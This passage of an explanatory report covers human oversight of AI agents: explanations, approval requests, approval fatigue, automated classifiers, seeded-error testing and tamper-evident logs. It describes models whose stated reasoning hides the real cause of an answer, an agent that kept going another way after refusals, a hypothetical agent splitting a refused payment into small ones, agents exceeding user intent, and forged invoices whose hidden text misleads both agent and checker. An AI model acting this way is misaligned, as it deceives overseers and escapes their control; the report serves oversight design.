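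A more basic weakness of Criterion 4 is that it requires only that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not that they actually do so. The agency mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases. Software that links to every study could therefore meet the criterion even if no doctor ever opened one.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

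In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of beer and book reviews and to answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved people's results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

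*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for language models. In its preregistered experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. So a polished explanation can do harm by hiding contradictions that would have warned the reader.

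Explanations can lead to more correct decisions and still raise costs if they make a clerk accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. Suppose 95 of 100 recommendations are right. Without explanations, the clerk accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, which makes 79 correct decisions. With explanations, the clerk accepts 90% and 60%, which makes 87.5 correct decisions on average. But wrong payments rise from two to three. If a needless rejection costs €10 and a wrong payment €20,000, the cost per 100 recommendations rises from €40,190 to €60,095. A company should therefore measure separately how often people accept right and wrong recommendations.

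Professional training does not reliably solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. A deliberately biased AI lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which areas of the X-ray had influenced the AI, accuracy was 9.1 points below the starting level, and the small recovery could have been due to chance. With a normal AI, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them.

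*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference to this. The tasks varied widely, so explanations may still help with some of them, but the result is a good reason not to assume that they do.

### Making it easy to check

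In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check than to work out alone. People also checked more when a correct answer earned them more money. People who accept wrong advice may therefore have decided that checking is not worth the effort.

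For the pump invoice, the agent could link to a 12-page delivery file or show the line "36 received" from that file next to the "40" on the invoice. Both options give the clerk the same evidence, but the side-by-side figures take only seconds to compare. A fluent paragraph on why the delivery seems incomplete would take longer to read, and the clerk would still have to check it.

Designers can also make people think before they accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. A company that chooses its screens by user satisfaction could therefore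 pick the least protective one.

Most of these participants were online workers doing short tasks, without a clerk's years of experience with the same suppliers or a clerk's responsibility for a lost €48,000. The maze results also come from puzzles where the explanation could show whether the answer was right. This is rarely possible with an invoice, because every document in the file may match even when the account belongs to a fraudster.

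### Time pressure and extra information

A more detailed explanation takes longer to read. In the earlier security case, the analyst needs nine of the 12 available minutes to notice the alert, decide and disconnect the server. If a longer explanation adds four minutes of reading, the analyst disconnects the server a minute too late.

The FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people cannot adequately consider other information. It cites a 2004 conference paper, which predates today's AI systems. A more recent experiment with logic puzzles, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024), found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI help worked best. People who tended to over-rely on AI also used the help differently from those who did not. A company therefore cannot assume that an explanation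 tested with relaxed users will work during an emergency.

Extra information about a recommendation does not always slow people down. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct several unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended a main plan and a backup. The main plan was wrong in three of every eight missions. When the screen included the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, people chose better, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. However, the display was built for one task, and an error rate of three in eight gives people much more reason to stay alert than a payment clerk has when seeing one error in several hundred invoices.

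Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees expected AI agents to reduce routine administration but require more mental effort and supervision. These are expectations, not measurements, but a hospital can test them by timing how long staff take to review an agent's advice and including that time in the cost of using the agent.

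When time is short, training can replace part of the explanation, as it does for pilots. If an analyst knows how the agent detects data theft and which harmless backups tend to trigger false alarms, the analyst needs only the facts of the current case, such as the server, the destination and the amount of data copied so far.

### Evidence a reader can check and reasons a model states

A clerk can check the claim "The delivery note lists 36 pumps" by opening the note. "I advise holding the payment mainly because the account changed" is a claim about what happened inside the model, which the clerk cannot inspect. Both kinds of claim often appear in the same paragraph, and the accuracy of one is weak evidence for the accuracy of the other.

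In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed how far a model's explanation can differ from the actual reason for its answer. They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions too, but explained their choice with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern.

Newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out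 the hint, so the length of an explanation does not show that it is honest.

Stated reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing its reasoning out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated this kind of test with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model could not use a hint without working through it in writing, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used the hint. Many business recommendations are not that hard. A model can probably decide to pay a supplier because the name is familiar, without writing anything down.

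These results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently. Until someone has tested the model it uses, a company that requires a rationale should treat that rationale as a list of claims to verify. Software can check some of these claims, for instance by confirming that the amount the agent quotes appears in the linked invoice. A rationale with no checkable facts should not count towards the requirement.

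The company can also test what influences a recommendation by changing one fact and running the agent again. If it puts the old account number back into the pump case and the agent recommends paying, the account change mattered. If the agent still advises holding the payment, the account change may still have mattered, because the missing pumps might be enough on their own to produce that advice. The company would have to change each fact separately and then both together, and repeat the runs, since a model can give different answers to the same input. This is too slow for every invoice but feasible for a monthly sample.

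### Signs that an explanation is not working

The clearest sign that explanations aren't helping people judge recommendations is that people accept wrong ones as readily as correct ones. If a clerk accepts 96% of correct recommendations and 94% of wrong ones, the explanations hardly help the clerk tell them apart. If real errors are too rare to measure this, a test with deliberately inserted errors can supply enough wrong cases.

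Another sign is that the clerk rarely opens the sources. If the clerk handled 200 high-consequence recommendations in a quarter and opened a linked document in only three cases, the links mostly serve to reassure the clerk. There may be a harmless reason, such as a screen that already shows the decisive line of the delivery note. The company should therefore look at cases that the screen alone could not have settled, such as a changed account number, and ask how the clerk decided.

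Explanations may also read the same for good and bad advice. To test this, the company can take 40 past recommendations, half of them wrong, and ask someone who does not know the outcomes to judge from the explanations which were wrong. Guessing would give a score of about 20, and is unlikely to give 27 or more. A score near 20 would suggest that the explanations do not help a reader spot errors. Longer explanations probably won't fix this, so the company should look for what distinguished the wrong cases, such as an unconfirmed account or a missing delivery note, and put that fact on the first line of the explanation.

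## Designing approvals that catch errors

With the recommendation-only agent, the clerk may notice a wrong amount while entering a payment at the bank, but the approval-dependent agent sends the money after one click. Like a recommendation, the approval request has to show any information that would make the clerk refuse, and the clerk has to read it. People who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of the unwanted actions in one 2026 experiment and 14% in another.

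### What an approval request has to show

Suppose the payment agent now wants to pay for the 36 pumps that the warehouse has received. Its approval request could look like this:

| What the clerk needs to know | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| The exact effect | Sends €43,200 from the company's main account today |
| Who receives the money | The pump supplier, at an account ending in 4417; the last payment went to a different account |
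| Whether anyone can undo it | Only if the recipient agrees to send the money back |
| Why it needs approval | It exceeds €5,000, and nobody has confirmed the new account |
| What happens if nobody answers | The request expires at 5 pm on Wednesday, the agent sends nothing, and the company owes a €96 late fee |

Many agents show the command they are about to run but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that misused their access to files and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run. Public reports are not a representative sample, so the count does not measure how common the problem is.

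The payment service should fill in the amount and the account number, because the agent might describe them wrongly or persuasively. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that checks the actions of the company's coding agent and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the classifier so that they cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A clerk can be persuaded in the same way. The agent can still give its reasons, but they should appear below the facts from the payment service.

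Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to AI agents. They recommend that an approval request show whether and how the action can be undone, with a stronger warning if it can't.

They also want people to be able to refuse a whole approach, not just a single action. One interviewee had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The payment company could have the same problem if its agent is allowed to pay small invoices without approval. After the clerk refuses the €43,200 payment, the agent could send nine payments of €4,800 to the same unconfirmed account. The clerk therefore needs a second button that blocks all payments to that account until someone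 confirms the account, and the payment service has to enforce the block.

### An experiment with 18 decisions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant for one scripted day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks.

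One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model passed on to them. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model-filtered requests | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
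| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The 53.9% also measures human attention, because the model passed all seven excess actions on to a person. The model had removed eight harmless requests, leaving ten, of which seven were excess actions. People still did not block more of the excess actions than the group that saw every request, so seeing fewer requests did not make them more careful over such a short session.

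The rules decided little in advance, since 114 of the 140 were set to "ask". In the group that wrote rules, 148 excess actions went ahead. People had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. This group approved 67% of the excess actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Yan could not determine why. The people who wrote rules did not feel noticeably less in control than the others.

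After adjustment, the rules group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The difference between the rules group and the model-filtered group was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups were small, and Yan recruited more people into the rules group alone after the initial random assignment. Without these later recruits, the rules group's rate was 25 points lower than that of the group that approved every action, but this estimate is based on only 16 people who wrote rules.

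Users sometimes welcome an excess action. In the group that had to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, probably because it seemed helpful. Excluding that action, the group's blocking rate would have been 68%.

### An experiment with planted commands

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of the classifier against human review. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

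The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click fastest may also reach 50 requests soonest.

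Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify changing it. The post also does not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Why the results differ so much

The errors to catch were far more common in Yan's experiment, where seven of 18 actions exceeded the task, than in Anthropic's test, where one planted command appeared among dozens of ordinary ones. Yan's participants only had to decide whether to approve actions, while each request interrupted the Anthropic testers' coding. Yan also described every action in plain language with the amount or recipient, which is easier to judge than a computer command.

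The severity of the errors does not explain the gap, because people refused a $12 travel insurance policy more often than a clearly dangerous command. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. Neither group had its own money or files at stake, so both experiments may understate how carefully people review at work.

The payment clerk's situation resembles both experiments. Wrong payments are rare and the requests are repetitive, as in the coding study, but the clerk reads plain language and reviews payments as part of the job. Until the company has tested its own clerks, it should plan for them to catch anywhere from 14% to 60% of wrong payments.

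### What developers report about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overestimate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse.

People who carefully check one part of an agent's work do not necessarily check the rest as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. A finance manager who checks every figure in a monthly report may likewise approve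 the payments behind it without close review.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers review actions more carefully either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

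In the survey, developers who viewed changed lines of code side by side with the old ones were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without scrutiny. This correlation doesn't establish that side-by-side viewing makes developers more careful, but it is another reason to show the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side.

Wu and colleagues also cite usage records from Claude Code in which experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have replaced approving actions with watching the agent and interrupting it. That can work for an agent that spends an hour writing code, but a wrong payment goes out within a second, too fast for someone to stop it.

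Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a preference. If the payment software offered to stop asking about any supplier the clerk had approved ten times, a tired clerk would gradually switch off the review without deciding to.

### What review costs

The one minute per payment assumed earlier is enough to compare an invoice with its order. If the clerk also checks the account number and the delivery note, three minutes is more realistic. Checking all 400 payments would then take 20 hours a day, the work of two and a half full-time clerks. Checking only the 40 large ones would take two hours.

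Suppose 1% of the payments, or four a day, are wrong. If the clerks catch 60% of them, about 1.6 wrong payments go out each day. At the 13.6% catch rate from the coding study, about 3.5 go out, and the company pays for 20 hours of work that stops one wrong payment every two days.

Reviewing only the large payments can protect more money than reviewing all of them. If large payments average €20,000, small ones average €1,000, and both are wrong equally often, then €8,000 is at risk in large payments and €3,600 in small ones on an average day. A clerk who reviews only the large payments and catches 60% of the errors saves €4,800. If reviewing all 400 payments lowers the catch rate to 13.6%, the clerks save only about €1,600. Reviewing all of them protects more money only if the catch rate stays above about 41%.

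The small payments still need the enforced limit on their total, because fraudsters may start sending invoices for €4,900.

### Approving plans and batches

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. People may think harder about a plan because it comes before the work and describes the whole task. But they may also reject plans for reasons other than errors, such as wanting a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

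Reviewing a plan is a good way to correct the agent's direction before it has done much work, but it is less useful for checking details that do not exist yet. The clerk might sensibly approve "Pay all invoices due this week" on Monday, before a forged invoice arrives on Wednesday. Consequential steps under an approved plan therefore still need their own approval or enforced limits.

When software can hold back an agent's changes, people can review them in a batch after the work is finished. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user, who could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before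 with fewer interruptions. Zhong and colleagues still require approval before an agent reads a secret, because a later review can't undo the disclosure.

Payments suit this approach because the company can hold them all until late afternoon. The clerk can then spot duplicate invoices, which are hard to notice when they arrive three hours apart. The screen should put unusual payments first and let the clerk remove one without rejecting the rest. A single "approve all" button under 40 payments would lead the clerk to approve by reflex again.

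### Adding a second person

If clerks' misses are independent, two attentive clerks who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84%. Two inattentive clerks who each catch 14% will together catch only 26%, far less than the 60% that one attentive clerk catches. The company should therefore fix the first review before paying for a second.

The two reviews are also unlikely to be independent. A second clerk who can see the first approval may assume the first clerk did the checking, and the first may check less carefully, knowing someone else will look. Giving the clerks different tasks helps. One can compare the invoice with the order and the delivery note, while the other calls the supplier about any change of account.

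### Should automated review replace routine approvals?

The strongest argument for automated review is that people have often already stopped reviewing. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, users had let the agent act without asking them first. For these users, even an imperfect classifier adds review where there was none. Software also does not get tired, and the classifier's blocking rate stayed flat however long a session lasted.

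Anthropic's results from real use are less clear. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may work on riskier tasks.

Anthropic's earlier post gives a less favorable figure for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

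The next table applies these two rates to the payment company, with the same assumptions about errors and amounts as before. It also assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, and that the clerk spends three minutes on each payment the software blocks and always decides correctly.

| Arrangement | Clerk time per day | Wrong payments sent per day | Their value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks approve all 400 and catch 60% | 20 hours | 1.6 | €4,600 |
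| Clerks approve all 400 and catch 13.6% | 20 hours | 3.5 | €10,000 |
| A clerk approves the 40 large ones and catches 60% | 2 hours | 3.8 | €6,800 |
| Two clerks each approve the 40 large ones and catch 60% | 4 hours | 3.7 | €4,900 |
| Software reviews all 400 and catches 83% | 15 minutes | 0.7 | €2,000 |
| Software reviews all 400, and a clerk also approves the 40 large ones | 2 hours 15 minutes | 0.6 | €1,200 |

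Automated review's strong result here depends on the 83% figure, which comes from coding and may not hold for payments. A forged invoice may look exactly like a real one, so it can be harder to spot than a command that deletes a database. If the software caught only 40% of wrong payments, about €7,000 a day would go out wrongly, slightly more than with a clerk who reviews only the large payments.

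One objection to using a classifier as the approver is that the company can no longer trace a wrong payment to the clerk who approved it. Responsibility then has to lie with whoever chose the classifier, set its rules and accepted its error rate, and the company must name that person beforehand. If only a model approves an agent's actions, the agent also counts as bounded autonomous and must have the limits and stop controls required for that category.

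*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that software cannot replace people here because only the user knows what the user wants. The classifier's mistakes support this argument. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a payment agent told to "settle the account" with a supplier might pay an invoice that the company disputes.

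As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 production systems asked people to approve actions while the agent worked, and none relied on a model alone. Anthropic's change in August moves away from asking people for approval, though Claude Code still returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

Wang and colleagues also point out that an attack that fools the agent may fool the model checking it. A forged invoice could contain text that misleads both. Anthropic reduces this risk by not showing the classifier the documents that the agent has read. For payments, however, a checker that cannot see the invoice cannot compare it with the order. Ordinary software without a language model can make that comparison and does not follow instructions hidden in the text.

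Human reviewers, too, can miss the same errors as a model. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers blocked six of those, or 5%. They blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The last row of the table is therefore probably too optimistic, since the clerk may overlook the same forged invoices as the software.

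Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even in the post that made auto mode the default. The payment company could reasonably let software review small payments within enforced limits and have a clerk approve large ones. The clerk should use evidence the software doesn't have, such as a phone call to the supplier.

### Running a seeded-error test

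To measure its own catch rate, the company should plant errors that resemble the agent's real mistakes or attempted fraud, such as an account number with one changed digit or an invoice the company has already paid. The payment service keeps a hidden list of the planted requests and refuses to send them even if the clerk approves. The company should confirm that this block works before the test begins. Clerks should know that tests take place, but not which requests are tests.

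Suppose the company adds two seeded errors a day to the 40 large payments for 25 working days, and the clerk catches 40 of the 50. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. At a 1% error rate, the company can expect about nine wrong large payments in a month of 22 working days. The clerk would miss about 1.8 of them, or between one and three given the confidence interval.

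The real catch rate is probably somewhat lower. With two seeded errors a day, nearly 6% of the requests are wrong instead of 1%, which may keep the clerk more alert than usual. Seeding fewer errors per day would make the test more realistic but longer. The seeded errors should appear at different times of day, since the clerk may be less careful in the late afternoon than in the morning.

An overall catch rate can hide a low rate for a serious type of error. The 40 catches might consist of all 25 duplicate invoices but only 15 of the 25 changed account numbers, which are the errors that send money to fraudsters. The catch rate for changed account numbers would then be 60%, with an interval of about 41% to 77%. The company should set a minimum catch rate for each type of error before the test starts.

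It also has to measure how often the clerk refuses correct payments. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action refused about 6% of the necessary ones. At that rate, the clerk would hold up two or three correct large payments a day.

If the company then redesigns the screen and the clerk catches 45 of the next 50 errors, the improvement could still be due to chance. The company would need about 200 seeded errors for each version to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 90%. Fifty are enough to detect a review that is failing badly, but too few to determine which of two decent screens is better.

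If approvers catch too few errors, the company should first check how many requests they receive and what each request shows. A clerk cannot catch a changed account number if the screen leaves it out. If approvers still miss too many errors, the company should treat the agent as acting alone.

The company can also send the same 50 errors through its automated reviewer. If the clerk misses ten and the software misses eight, they would be expected to miss one or two of the same errors by chance. If they miss the same six, the two reviews share a weakness, and the company needs a different kind of check for those payments.

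## Recording what an agent did and explaining it afterwards

If a wrong payment gets past both the clerk and the software, the company has to work out what happened from records that already exist. It needs the same records to give an honest answer to a supplier, an auditor or a rejected applicant.

### What to log for each kind of agent

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine lists what a workplace agent's log should show: which agent acted, who or what started the task, what authority the agent used, which tools and resources it accessed, what it did, and what changed as a result. This list suits an agent that acts alone, but when an agent advises or asks for approval, the log also has to record what the person did.

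| Kind of agent | What the log contains | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-only | The inputs as they were at the time, the agent's version, its recommendation and the person's decision | Whether the data, the agent or the person was wrong |
| Approval-dependent | The same, plus the exact request the approver saw, when they opened and answered it, any changes they made, and the result | Whether the approver could have noticed the error |
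| Bounded autonomous | Inputs, version and result, plus every tool call, each limit checked, the state before and after, and every refusal or handover to a person | Where the error began and whether the limits worked |

To record inputs as they were at the time, the log needs a copy of them or a link to a version that nobody can change. If it links only to a supplier's current record and a clerk corrects that record in June, an investigator in July will see the corrected account number and wonder why the agent flagged it.

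The version covers the whole deployment, including the agent's instructions and anything it has stored from earlier work. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in fields such as power grids and robotics, lists documented memory updates and versioned policies among the conditions for accountability. An agent that noted in March that a supplier "always sends duplicates" may ignore a genuine invoice in May, and without a record of that note nobody could explain why. Some company platforms assemble a new set of tools for an agent in each session. Hsu and colleagues want such platforms to keep an unalterable record of what the agent was allowed to do in each one.

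One entry for the bounded autonomous payment agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay invoice 3108, €950, to a known supplier |
| Started by | Morning payment run, agent version 14 |
| Limits checked | €950 against €5,000; €302,150 in the past 24 hours, including this payment, against €400,000 |
| State before | Invoice open; account number unchanged since March |
| Tool calls | Four, each with its input and result |
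| State after | Invoice marked as paid; bank confirmation received at 10:41:07 |

The figures in the third row matter because if the entry read only "limits: passed", nobody could later discover that the running total had wrongly reset to zero at midnight.

Refused payments belong in the log even though no money moves. If the payment service blocks nine attempts to pay the same unconfirmed account, the company's bank balance doesn't change, but someone should find out why the agent kept trying. The agent's stated reasons are also worth keeping as a record of what it told people, though they may not be what caused the action.

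### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that writes its own log can leave things out or get them wrong. It might also delete entries while clearing disk space, or because a forged invoice contains an instruction to do so. The systems that carry out the actions should therefore write the entries. For example, the payment service should log each payment, and the agent should hold no credential that lets it change or delete those entries.

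People can alter logs as well, including the team that runs the agent and would rather not explain a mistake. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the data gives a different fingerprint. The logging service calculates the fingerprint hₙ of each entry eₙ from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

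hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If someone changes entry 50, its stored fingerprint no longer matches. They could recalculate it, but then entry 51 would no longer match, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with full control of the system could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to its auditor every hour. If anyone then rewrites an older entry, the new chain won't match the fingerprint the auditor holds.

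This protects entries after they are written, but it doesn't detect entries that were false from the start or never made. To catch those, the company has to compare the log with a source it does not control, such as a bank statement. If the statement shows 361 payments and the log shows 360, one payment was not logged.

The company also has to decide what happens when the logging service fails. Stopping payments is the safe choice, since a few hours' delay does little harm and an unrecorded payment is hard to investigate. The power-line agent should still cut power during an emergency and store its log entries locally until the service returns.

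### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

Three provisions of the EU AI Act cover logs for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or public benefits. They would probably not apply to a supplier-payment agent. The European Commission provides the text of *Article 12* and *Article 26*, and activeMind.legal provides *Article 19*.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | Minimum retention |
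|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events over its lifetime | None given |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

Both retention periods must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, sets a different period. Financial institutions that already have record-keeping duties under EU financial services law keep the logs with those records.

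Article 12 requires records that help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after it is on the market, and oversee its operation, but it does not specify which events to record. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. For those systems, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Inputs that led to no match are not required, which protects passers-by but also means that nobody can use a log with only these fields to study the people the system missed.

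The words "under its control" leave another gap, because the company using the agent may have no logs to keep if a vendor runs it on the vendor's own servers. The vendor has its own duty to keep logs, but the company should secure access to them by contract, since it will have to answer the rejected applicant.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the same start dates for all three provisions as for the oversight duties in Article 14. These are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private lender could therefore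 install a credit agent in November 2027 and avoid the logging duties for years, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. However, AI models change so often that few agents are likely to stay the same for that long.

The duties may also be lighter for some regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a new power for the European Commission to limit certain requirements where product law already gives equal protection. The power covers Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so the deployer's duty to keep logs would remain. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

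### The standards are still drafts

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open, and the EU gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging, will define common requirements and an information model for recording events. According to iTeh Standards' January 2026 catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft went out for comment and vote in November 2025, and publication is listed for 14 June 2027. That would be less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

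The European standard started as a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, but now has three parts. The project entry at ISS, Serbia's standards body, still lists the single draft. The part on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national members for comment in May 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the second part, on transparency. DIN, Germany's standards body, opened the third part, on human oversight, for public comment until 7 October 2026 (*DIN's AI trustworthiness framework (2026)*).

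In June 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* listed the logging part as "not harmonised". Following a standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance only if the standard is harmonised, meaning that the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. If a seller claims that an agent "meets the EU logging standard", the buyer should ask for a list of the fields it logs rather than rely on that claim.

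### How older fields match the record to speed and autonomy

Stock markets had to deal with machines that act faster than people long before AI agents. The EU's 2017 rules on clock synchronisation limited how far traders' clocks could differ from Coordinated Universal Time. The limit was one second for trading by telephone, one millisecond for most electronic trading, and 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading, which also required time stamps in steps of a microsecond or finer. The EU replaced these rules in 2025, when it extended the duty to more kinds of firms, so a trading firm should check the current text for exact figures.

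The scale exists because investigators need to know which event came first. If two clocks can each be wrong by up to ε, the order of two events is certain only when their time stamps differ by more than 2ε. If the clocks are accurate to one second and the time stamps are 1.5 seconds apart, an investigator cannot tell whether a clerk blocked a supplier before or after the agent paid it. By the same reasoning, a company can use clocks accurate to a second to record a clerk's approvals, but it needs more accurate clocks for several agents that react to one another within milliseconds.

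Driving rules link what a car must record to its autonomy. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The car must record when the system was switched on or off, when and why the system prompted the driver to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and when it stopped the car because nobody responded. Time stamps need to be accurate only to one second, but if several events share a time stamp, the record must show their order. The data must survive a crash, and the manufacturer must protect it against manipulation.

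These records are short because they are meant to show whether the system or the person was driving. An ordinary car doesn't need them because a person is always driving. For the same reason, an agent's log should have separate entries for handovers. If the payment agent passes an odd invoice to a clerk at 4:58 pm and the clerk goes home at 5 pm, the company needs to know who was responsible for it overnight.

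### What people are owed after a decision

A log is useful to the company and its auditors, but a person refused a loan will not read it. EU law gives that person two overlapping rights to an explanation.

| | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
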